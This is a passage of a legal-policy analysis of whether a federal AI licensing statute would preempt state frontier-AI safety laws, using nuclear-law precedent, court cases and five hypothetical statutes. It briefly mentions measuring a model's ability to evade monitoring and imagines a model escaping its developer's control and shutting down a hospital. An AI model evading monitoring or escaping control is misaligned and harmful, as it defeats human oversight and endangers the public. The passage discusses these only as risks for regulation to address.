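Congress could base the licence on what a model can do. For example, it might require permission to release any model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, whatever its training compute. This threshold would be tied directly to the danger, which is why Altman told the Senate in 2023 that it would be more accurate. It also would not go out of date each time an algorithm improved.

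The difficulty is choosing what to measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but identified three drawbacks. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, gives the details.

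The main drawback of pretraining loss is that it doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model but scores lower on Anthropic's measure of overall capability (137 against 149), so a limit on pretraining loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Developers could also make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and they might shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries more risk of misaligned behaviour. Kaplan suggested also tracking overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

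These proposals are for voluntary limits, but a legislature would face the same problems, and a court would face others. To decide whether a model exceeds 10^26 operations, a judge can look at the developer's records of how many chips it used and for how long. Lawyers can argue about what to include, but the question is still one of arithmetic. Whether a model gives "substantial help" with a weapon depends on who takes the test, how hard they try, what tools they have, and whether the testers have removed the model's safeguards, so competent experts could run different tests and reach opposite conclusions.

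Each side would also have to make an awkward argument. A developer that wanted federal law to displace a state rule would have to show that its own model was dangerous enough to need a federal licence. The state would have to argue that the model was dangerous enough to justify the state's rule but not dangerous enough to need a federal licence. If the tests were classified, as they would be under S. 2938, the state's lawyers might not be able to see the evidence.

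A capability threshold also creates a timing problem. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but it learns what the model can do only by testing it. Those capabilities can change even after release, because users can connect the model to new software without altering its weights. A model could therefore move into the federal field when someone discovers a better way to use it.

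Congress could make litigation much simpler by having an agency list the covered models by name, because a judge would only have to check whether a model was on the list. Under President Trump's June 2026 order, the director of the NSA similarly decides which models are covered. The states' authority would depend on how quickly the agency worked, and a state that disagreed with a listing would face the same technical dispute in a lawsuit against the agency. But everyone would know which rules applied in the meantime.

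### How the Atomic Energy Act draws its lines

Congress defined the nuclear field largely by physical materials, and a chemist with the right equipment can usually determine whether a substance is special nuclear, source or byproduct material.

Radium occurs naturally, and the original definitions left it out, so the states regulated it for decades even though its radiation can be as harmful as that of materials the AEC licensed. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress added radium sources made for commercial, medical or research use to the definition of byproduct material, amid fears that terrorists would use them in a dirty bomb. Until then, the field had covered only materials that met the definitions, leaving similar hazards outside them to the states.

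States could regulate radium while the AEC had exclusive authority over comparable materials. This is good evidence against defining the preempted field in AI as catastrophic risk from models of any size. So states should be able to regulate a dangerous model below the compute threshold, unless Congress wrote the AI statute more broadly.

The Atomic Energy Act also uses quantities, but for a different purpose. Under section 274, the NRC can hand a state authority over special nuclear material only in amounts too small to form a critical mass. The NRC's regulations set the limits at 350 grams of uranium-235, 200 grams of uranium-233 and 200 grams of plutonium. For a mixture, the fractions of each limit must add up to no more than one. A laboratory with 175 grams of uranium-235 and 50 grams of each of the others would be exactly at the limit:

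175/350 + 50/200 + 50/200 = 1

The sum resembles adding up the computing used in each stage of a model's training, but the nuclear limits are based on physics. No engineering method can make a few grams of plutonium explode, whereas AI researchers routinely get the same capability from less computing.

Material below the limit also stays in the federal field. The NRC regulates a laboratory's 100 grams of plutonium unless the state has signed an agreement to regulate it. The quantity only determines what the NRC may hand over to states. Congress could copy this for AI by giving a federal agency authority over all dangerous models and letting it transfer the smaller ones to states with competent regulators. None of the current proposals does this.

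The Atomic Energy Act gives nuclear officials more freedom to extend the field than the FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary. They can classify a new substance as special nuclear material if they find that it can release substantial atomic energy and that classifying it serves national security. The president must agree in writing, and the decision must then be submitted to Congress 30 days before it takes effect. Congress can therefore let an agency widen a field while keeping some political control over the decision.

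Congress has also preserved state authority over some materials that the federal regulator exempts. In 1986 and 1990 the NRC announced policies for exempting some slightly radioactive waste as "below regulatory concern". Congress cancelled those policies in the Energy Policy Act of 1992. The 1992 act also said that if the NRC later exempted low-level waste from regulation, the Atomic Energy Act would not stop states from regulating, on the basis of radiation hazard, the waste's disposal or off-site incineration.

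The 1992 provision suggests that members of Congress thought the states' authority would be in doubt without it. That doubt was reasonable, because a company could have argued that an exemption was itself a federal safety decision. An AI statute could similarly preserve state authority over models that fall below the federal threshold or that the agency exempts.

### Whether anyone may regulate below the line

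Without such a sentence, a developer could argue that Congress regulated large models and deliberately left smaller ones free of regulation. Oil companies made a similar argument in *Puerto Rico v. Isla Petroleum* (1988).

Congress authorised federal controls on oil prices in 1973, during an embargo, and let that authority expire in 1981. In 1986 Puerto Rico taxed oil refiners, forbade wholesalers to pass the tax on to retailers, limited wholesalers' profit margins and required 15 days' notice of price increases. The companies argued that Congress had ended price controls because it wanted a free market, and that Puerto Rico therefore could not bring them back.

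The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this without dissent. Justice Scalia wrote that "unenacted approvals, beliefs, and desires are not laws". Once the federal controls had expired, no statute remained that could displace Puerto Rico's rules.

But Scalia also wrote that if a comprehensive federal scheme is still in force and intentionally leaves part of its field uncontrolled, a court may infer that the states may not control that part either. Kennedy later quoted this passage in *Arizona*. Scalia's example was natural gas. In 1978 Congress removed some gas purchases from federal price regulation but kept a comprehensive scheme for the industry, and the Court held in 1986 that the states still could not regulate those purchases.

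An AI licensing statute would be in force, so a developer would rely on the gas case. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on how the court had defined the field. If the field is the safety of models above the threshold, smaller models fall outside it and the states may regulate them. If the field is catastrophic risk from any AI, smaller models are inside it, and Congress has arguably decided that they should go unregulated.

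Courts are cautious about treating a decision not to regulate as a ban on state law, as a boating accident case shows. In July 1995 Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a ski boat and died when its propeller struck her. Her husband sued the manufacturer in Illinois because the motor had no propeller guard. In 1990 the Coast Guard had decided not to require guards, after an advisory committee studied the question for 18 months. The manufacturer argued that this decision also bound the states.

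In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let the lawsuit continue. Justice Stevens wrote that the Coast Guard had found only that the accident data did not justify a federal rule and that no single propeller guard suited every boat. The Coast Guard had not decided that propeller guards were unsafe or that states should not require them. In *Ray*, by contrast, the Court had said that Washington's tug rule would fall if federal officials decided that no such rule was appropriate.

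An AI agency's explanation for not licensing smaller models could matter just as much. If the agency said it had too little evidence about those models, states could probably regulate them. If it found that rules for smaller models would do more harm than good, and that nobody should impose them, a developer would have a much better case that federal law displaced state rules.

*Sprietsma* supports state statutes less than it supports lawsuits, however. The federal boating act had a savings clause for liability under state law, but Stevens suggested that the act might expressly occupy the field with respect to state statutes and regulations. Its preemption clause barred state safety standards that were not identical to a federal regulation. The Transportation Secretary assumed that this would invalidate existing state rules before federal ones replaced them, and so exempted all the existing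 rules the day after the president signed the act. A broad preemption clause in an AI statute could similarly leave smaller models without any safety rules, unless an official had the power to grant exemptions.

Leaving a model below the FRONTIER Act's line would not amount to a federal finding that the model is safe. A developer could argue that it does, because the Under Secretary must set the line so that it leaves out models that do not present catastrophic risk. That argument would be plausible if the Under Secretary could lower the line and had chosen not to. But under the bill as written, the line would stay at 10^26 even if the Under Secretary thought that smaller models had become dangerous.

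## How comprehensive an AI licensing statute would have to be

A threshold can determine which models need a federal licence, but not how much else the statute must contain before a court infers that Congress has excluded the states. The cases suggest that a federal licence to release a model would probably displace a state licence for the same model. California's requirement that developers publish a safety framework would be much harder to displace by implication. It would probably survive unless Congress licensed nearly everything a frontier developer does and also specified which powers states may have, as it did for nuclear materials in 1959.

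No court has ruled on such a statute, so these are inferences. A developer's case for an occupied field would run as follows:

1. The federal scheme covers the whole activity that the state wants to regulate.
2. The federal interest in that activity is dominant.
3. Nothing in the statute shows that Congress kept a role for the states.
4. Congress therefore occupied the field, and state catastrophic-risk laws fall.

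In *Rice*, Justice Douglas treated pervasive regulation and a dominant federal interest as separate signs that Congress meant to displace state law, so a developer challenging a state AI safety law could in theory win by showing only one. Relying on just one would be risky since *Garcia*, which required support in a statute's text and structure.

### Does the scheme cover the whole activity?

General-purpose models have so many uses that one federal scheme probably could not cover them all. The same model can draft a contract, tutor a child and look for flaws in a power company's software. Bullock observes that courts rarely, if ever, define a federal field so broadly that federal law displaces every state rule on an important technology. For example, courts held that the Federal Power Act of 1935 displaced most state regulation of interstate wholesale electricity sales, but state and local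 governments still license electricians, decide how deep to bury power lines and punish electricity theft.

The developer can reply that a field does not have to include every use. Radioactive materials also had many uses, and Congress defined that field by the radiation hazard they had in common. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock about the June House draft, offers another boundary, between AI models and the systems that people build with them. Companies produce perhaps dozens of significant new models a year, while the systems number in the hundreds of thousands or more. A state can often regulate the systems without regulating the models. For instance, a company that runs a chatbot can meet child safety rules with filters, account settings and human review, and it may not have trained the model.

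That boundary works better for children's chatbots than for catastrophic risk, because SB 53 also covers what a company does with a model before release. If Congress required a licence only for release, a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally for a year without applying for one. A state would have good reason to regulate that activity, since the federal scheme would not cover it. The developer's first premise is convincing only if the agency's authority begins with training or possession, as the AEC's did with reactors and nuclear materials.

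### Is the federal interest dominant?

Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for federal expertise is clearest for the development of general-purpose models and for extreme risks such as biological weapons. Federal agencies already have scientists and security specialists, and can recruit more than a state can. A developer would add that some of the relevant tests are classified, and that a released model becomes available in every state and to every foreign adversary at once.

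The states would answer that preventing mass casualties is a matter of public safety, one of their oldest responsibilities. Hung (2026) notes in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that courts are reluctant to assume Congress meant to displace a state's historic authority over health and safety. Justice Marshall also wrote for the Court in *Hillsborough County* that a subject's importance does not by itself create a dominant federal interest.

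Rubenstein (2025), in *Federalism & Algorithms*, considers it "far from clear" whether the presumption against preemption would protect state laws on AI models. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have protected the state's residents, which is a core state function, but it would also have regulated the most powerful models in the country, which affects national interests. Rubenstein adds that courts have applied the presumption inconsistently in other industries.

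National security covers only part of what the state acts regulate. A foreign government stealing a model's weights is plainly a federal concern. A model that escapes its developer's control and shuts down a hospital is also a local disaster, and that could happen without any foreign involvement. A judge could find a dominant federal interest in weapons tests and in protecting weights from spies, but not in whether a company publishes its safety plans.

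Congress could strengthen or weaken the case for preemption through the statute's statement of purpose. The U.S. Senate's S. 2938 opens by describing risks to national security, public safety, economic competitiveness, civil liberties and labour markets. A developer challenging a state law would cite "national security", and the state defending it would cite "public safety". The developer would have a better argument if Congress mentioned only weapons and foreign adversaries. Even then, a court would probably treat the federal interest as additional support for preemption and still look for a comprehensive regulatory scheme.

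### Does silence leave the states without a role?

A developer would argue that Congress gave every important decision to a federal agency and left the states nothing to do. Hung, writing about the failed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, replies that courts have never found Congress's silence persuasive in areas states have historically governed. That claim is too strong, because the Supreme Court held in *Burbank* that federal law displaced a local curfew even without an express preemption clause, though it did so by one vote and long before *Garcia*.

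A licensing statute that didn't mention preemption would be especially awkward for AI developers, because members of Congress have argued about preemption since 2025 and have drafted several clauses to displace state AI laws. If Congress passed the statute without such a clause, a state could argue that Congress knew how to displace SB 53 and chose not to. In *Arizona*, Justice Kennedy gave weight to proposals that Congress had considered and rejected. The developer could fairly answer that legislators often leave out a clause because they cannot agree on it, not because they have decided to keep state law. But that answer would only weaken the state's evidence, and the developer would still have no evidence from this history that Congress meant to displace state law.

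Contrary to the premise, a state role in the statute could help the developer. The role that Congress gave states in the Atomic Energy Act became the best evidence that it had excluded them from everything else.

The Supreme Court used similar reasoning about workplace safety in *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992). Illinois required certain people who worked with hazardous waste to hold a state licence, while federal rules already covered their safety training. Under the federal workplace safety act, a state could take over regulation of a subject that had a federal standard if the federal government approved its plan. Four justices reasoned that a state without an approved plan could not add its own rules, and a fifth agreed that federal law preempted the Illinois requirements. The four called this conflict preemption, but its effect on Illinois was much the same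 as that of field preemption. Hung reports that critics of the moratorium cite *Gade* as a warning against overly broad preemption, which is odd because the state lost the case.

### Whether a particular state law falls inside the field

A developer that established all three premises would still have to show that the state law falls within the field that federal law occupies. Appeals courts are divided over that question for Kalshi, another federally licensed business. Kalshi runs an exchange where people buy contracts that pay out if, say, a particular team wins a match. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates the exchange as a "designated contract market", and states have tried to apply their gambling laws to it.

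On 6 April 2026 the Third Circuit ruled two to one for Kalshi, upholding an order that stopped New Jersey from enforcing those laws against the company. The ruling was preliminary, so Kalshi needed to show only a reasonable likelihood of winning (ElHachem, 2026, *States Cannot Regulate Prediction Markets on Federally Registered Exchanges*). The court defined the field as trading on a federally designated exchange, not as gambling (Paul, Weiss, *A Divided Third Circuit Holds That the CFTC Has Exclusive Jurisdiction*). Later that month the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, called the field "sports gambling" and applied the presumption against preemption (DeFi Rate, *Kalshi’s Sports Contract Cases Turn on Three Textual Hurdles*).

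In August the Ninth Circuit held that Kalshi's sports contracts were bets and that Nevada could enforce its gaming laws. According to DeFi Rate's *New Jersey Asks Supreme Court to Decide Whether Prediction Markets Are Sportsbooks*, this disagreement is central to New Jersey's appeal, which the state filed on 2 September (NPR, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*, 2026). A Supreme Court ruling could affect AI cases, because the Court might explain how broadly to define a field when a federal licence overlaps with an old state power.

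In *Garcia*, defining the field narrowly allowed the state's prosecutions to proceed. In the Third Circuit, a narrow definition helped the licensed company instead, because trading on a federal exchange, unlike gambling, is mostly a federal subject. An AI developer could likewise try to define the field as the release of federally licensed models. That field would include a state licensing requirement and probably a state ban on dangerous releases, but a state duty to publish a document would fit less easily.

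The developer would also lack Kalshi's best textual argument. Congress gave the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over certain contracts on these exchanges, much as it had made federal authority over licensed warehouses exclusive before *Rice*. An AI statute that did not address state law would not include that kind of language.

### What legal writers expect

Legal writers disagree about how much federal regulation would be enough for preemption. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, requires the least. He thinks even voluntary federal best practices could be enough.

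Others think Congress has not yet done enough to displace state AI laws. The law firm Benesch concludes that federal AI regulation does not occupy the field and expects challengers to argue that particular state laws conflict with federal law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise concludes that displacing the state transparency laws would generally take an act of Congress. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act may already exclude the states, but only from regulating nuclear information.

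Hung would ask much more of Congress, arguing that if it claims a whole field, it takes on a "burden of capacity" and must show that it is ready to govern the subject itself. He developed this idea for the moratorium, which would have barred state rules without putting any federal agency in charge. The Supreme Court has not adopted it as a test, and in *Napier* an unused federal power was enough to displace state law. Still, a court would more easily infer that Congress meant to occupy the field if the agency reviewed models and enforced standards than if it did little regulating.

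Bullock argues that the scope of preemption should match the scope of federal policy. A comprehensive framework might justify broader preemption, while a federal package on frontier safety might reasonably displace state laws on the safe development of frontier models but not those on self-driving cars. Bullock is advising Congress rather than predicting how judges would rule, but a judge who defined the preempted field by the federal duties would limit preemption in a similar way.

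Rubenstein declines to make general predictions, because preemption cases nearly always depend on the details of the federal and state laws. He cautions against expecting an agency's regulations to cover the parts of the field that the statute leaves out. A federal agency can displace the law of all fifty states, but only through valid rules made under powers Congress gave it. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Under the major questions doctrine, they also demand clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. Rubenstein expects courts to strike down many federal AI regulations for these reasons. An agency with power only to keep a register could hardly give itself licensing power by rule.

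### Five hypothetical statutes

Five hypothetical statutes show which details matter most. Each covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts one federal agency in charge. None has an express preemption clause or a general savings clause.

- Statute A requires developers to register and to report training runs and safety incidents. The agency cannot refuse a registration.
- Statute B adds mandatory testing before release, as in S. 2938. The agency reports what it finds but cannot stop the release.
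- Statute C lets the agency write safety standards and forbids anyone to release a model without a licence under them.
- Statute D requires licences to train, hold, transfer and release a model. The agency sets security rules, and the statute also covers insurance and compensation for accidents.
- Statute E adds to D a section like section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act. The agency can hand defined powers to a state by agreement, such as inspecting the security of data centres, but must keep the licensing of training and release. States may also regulate models for purposes other than preventing catastrophes.

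*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes a system of federal approval that draws on the FAA, the FDA and the NRC. Before development begins, a developer would have to argue that the model will be safe to release. The developer would also need safeguards such as isolating the model from outside networks. This plan is closer to statute D than to C because the agency would be involved before there was a finished model to license.

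Each federal statute could encounter three kinds of state law. The first is a duty to publish and follow a safety framework, as in SB 53. The second is a ban, enforced in court by the state attorney general, on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The original RAISE Act paired such a ban with a duty to have reasonable safeguards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, 2025). The third is a state licensing requirement, which forbids releasing a model in the state until a state official approves it.

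The predictions in the table are inferences from the court decisions, not the findings of any scholar or court. They consider both field and conflict preemption, since a developer would plead both. High confidence means about a 90% chance that the prediction is right, moderate about 70%, and low slightly above 50%.

| Federal statute | Duty to publish and follow a framework | Ban on dangerous releases | State licence | Deciding feature |
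|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: registration and reporting | Survives (high) | Survives (high) | Survives (moderate) | The agency makes no decision about a model's safety |
| B: testing before release | Survives (high) | Survives (moderate) | Survives (moderate) | The agency tests models but cannot refuse a release |
| C: licence to release | Survives (moderate) | Falls (low) | Falls (moderate) | The agency decides whether a model is safe enough to release |
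| D: licences from training to release | Survives (low) | Falls (moderate) | Falls (high) | Federal control covers nearly the whole activity, but no text divides authority with the states |
| E: D plus defined state powers | Falls (moderate) | Falls (high) | Falls (high) | Congress specifies what the states may do |

### Why the predictions change

Under statute A, the agency does not decide whether a model is safe, so a state that bans a dangerous release does not contradict it. The statute would be more likely to displace a state's own register than its ban or licence, as happened with Newton's drone register.

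Statute B would give the federal government more information about a model, but the government still wouldn't decide whether the model is acceptable. The testing programme in S. 2938 is temporary and meant to inform later laws, so Congress has probably not finished regulating. A developer could argue that a state licence would interfere with the programme, but federal officials could test the model whether or not the state allowed its release.

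The agency's power to refuse approval under Statute C matters most for the state licence. If the agency approves a model and a state official then rejects it on the same safety grounds, the state has in effect overruled the agency. The Supreme Court objected to such a state veto in *First Iowa Hydro-Electric Cooperative v. Federal Power Commission* (1946). It held that a company seeking a federal licence for a dam did not need the permit that Iowa law also required, because two final authorities over one project would be unworkable. The Court let the county licence stand in *Hillsborough County*, but in that case the FDA had said it did not want to displace local rules.

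Under statute C, the release ban is about as likely to be displaced as to survive. It resembles Washington State's attempt to keep out federally certified tankers, which failed in *Ray*. But in *Wyeth* and *Sikkelee*, courts let plaintiffs argue under state law that a federally approved product was unsafe. Those plaintiffs sought damages, not the product's removal from the market, so *Ray* seems slightly closer to the release ban.

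SB 53's framework duty is safer from preemption because California does not decide whether a model may go ahead. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises the law because a company could promise to do almost nothing about catastrophic risk, and could drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. That is a serious weakness in a safety policy, but it would help California in a preemption case because the state never replaces the federal agency's safety standard with its own.

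Statute D resembles the Atomic Energy Act without section 274, and its effect on the framework duty is the hardest to predict. A judge could strike the duty down, relying on Justice White's remark in *PG&E* that the 1954 Act left the states no role in the matters it licensed. A judge who followed *Garcia* would look for a provision reserving safety disclosures for the federal agency, and statute D has none. The duty to follow a framework is more vulnerable than the duty to publish one. If the agency let a developer change a safety practice and California penalised the developer for departing from its published framework, there would be a real conflict between federal and state law.

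The compensation rules in statute D could help the states if they left most claims to state law, as Price-Anderson did, because that would show that Congress expected some state safety law to continue. If Congress instead replaced state claims for AI accidents with a single federal one, a court would have one more reason to strike down the release ban.

Unlike Statute D, Statute E reserves certain powers to the states and requires an agreement before a state can regulate beyond them. As the Eighth Circuit reasoned about Minnesota's radiation limits, there would be little point in requiring an agreement if a state could regulate without one. SB 53 would fall outside the reserved powers because its stated aim is to manage catastrophic risk. Oddly, giving the states new powers could make SB 53 more likely to be preempted, because a list of those powers is also evidence of what Congress left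 out.

Under statute E, the states would keep powers similar to those they have over nuclear plants, which the Congressional Research Service's *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* lists as need, reliability and cost. A state could refuse permission for a data centre because it would raise electricity bills, but not because the model trained there might be dangerous. Some legislators would surely be tempted to give an economic reason when their real concern was safety, as legislators in Vermont were.

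### Adding a savings clause or state enforcement

Congress could change these results by adding one sentence to the statute. It might copy the 1962 drug law and preserve state law unless it is in direct and positive conflict with the federal law. Or it might let state attorneys general enforce the federal duties without saying what happens to the states' own laws.

| Federal statute | With a savings clause | With state enforcement of federal duties |
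|---|---|---|
| A | All three state laws survive (high) | No real change |
| B | All three survive (high) | No real change |
| C | Framework duty survives (high); release ban survives (low); state licence falls (low) | Framework duty unchanged; release ban falls (moderate); state licence falls (moderate) |
| D | Framework duty survives (high); release ban survives (low); state licence falls (moderate) | Framework duty is an even bet; release ban falls (moderate); state licence falls (high) |
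| E | Framework duty survives (low); release ban falls (low); state licence falls (moderate) | All three still fall, with slightly more confidence about the framework duty |

A savings clause would remove most of the argument for field preemption, which is why it helps the framework duty so much under statute D. It would help a state licence less, because a state official who blocked a federally approved model would still create a conflict with federal law. Its effect on the release ban would be between these two, because a court might allow the ban in general but refuse to apply it to a model whose specific risks the agency had considered and accepted.

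Under statute E, a judge would have to reconcile a clause preserving state law with a section that lists the states' powers. Courts often prefer the more specific provision, which here would be the list. Congress could avoid the problem by naming the state laws it wanted to keep. It did something similar in 1967, when it overrode state car emission rules but let California, which already had its own, seek a waiver (Fu and Phillips-Robins).

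Letting states enforce federal rules is much weaker protection for state safety laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe a compromise on food labels in which Congress let states enforce the federal rules but not change them. If an AI statute had a similar arrangement, a developer could cite it as evidence that Congress had considered the states' role and limited it to enforcement. This would matter little under statutes A and B, because a state could enforce a federal reporting duty and also ban a dangerous release without contradicting federal law. Under C and D, the arrangement would make a separate state ban look more like it was competing with the federal standard.

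Congress could also tell judges how to resolve doubts about preemption. Jung quotes Anthropic's view that preemption should be "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority". If Congress wrote that rule into statutes A to D, a developer would find it very difficult to argue that the statute occupies the field, because that argument depends on what a court infers from the statute's silence. The rule would protect SB 53 less under statute E, where the developer could rely on the section that divides the powers.
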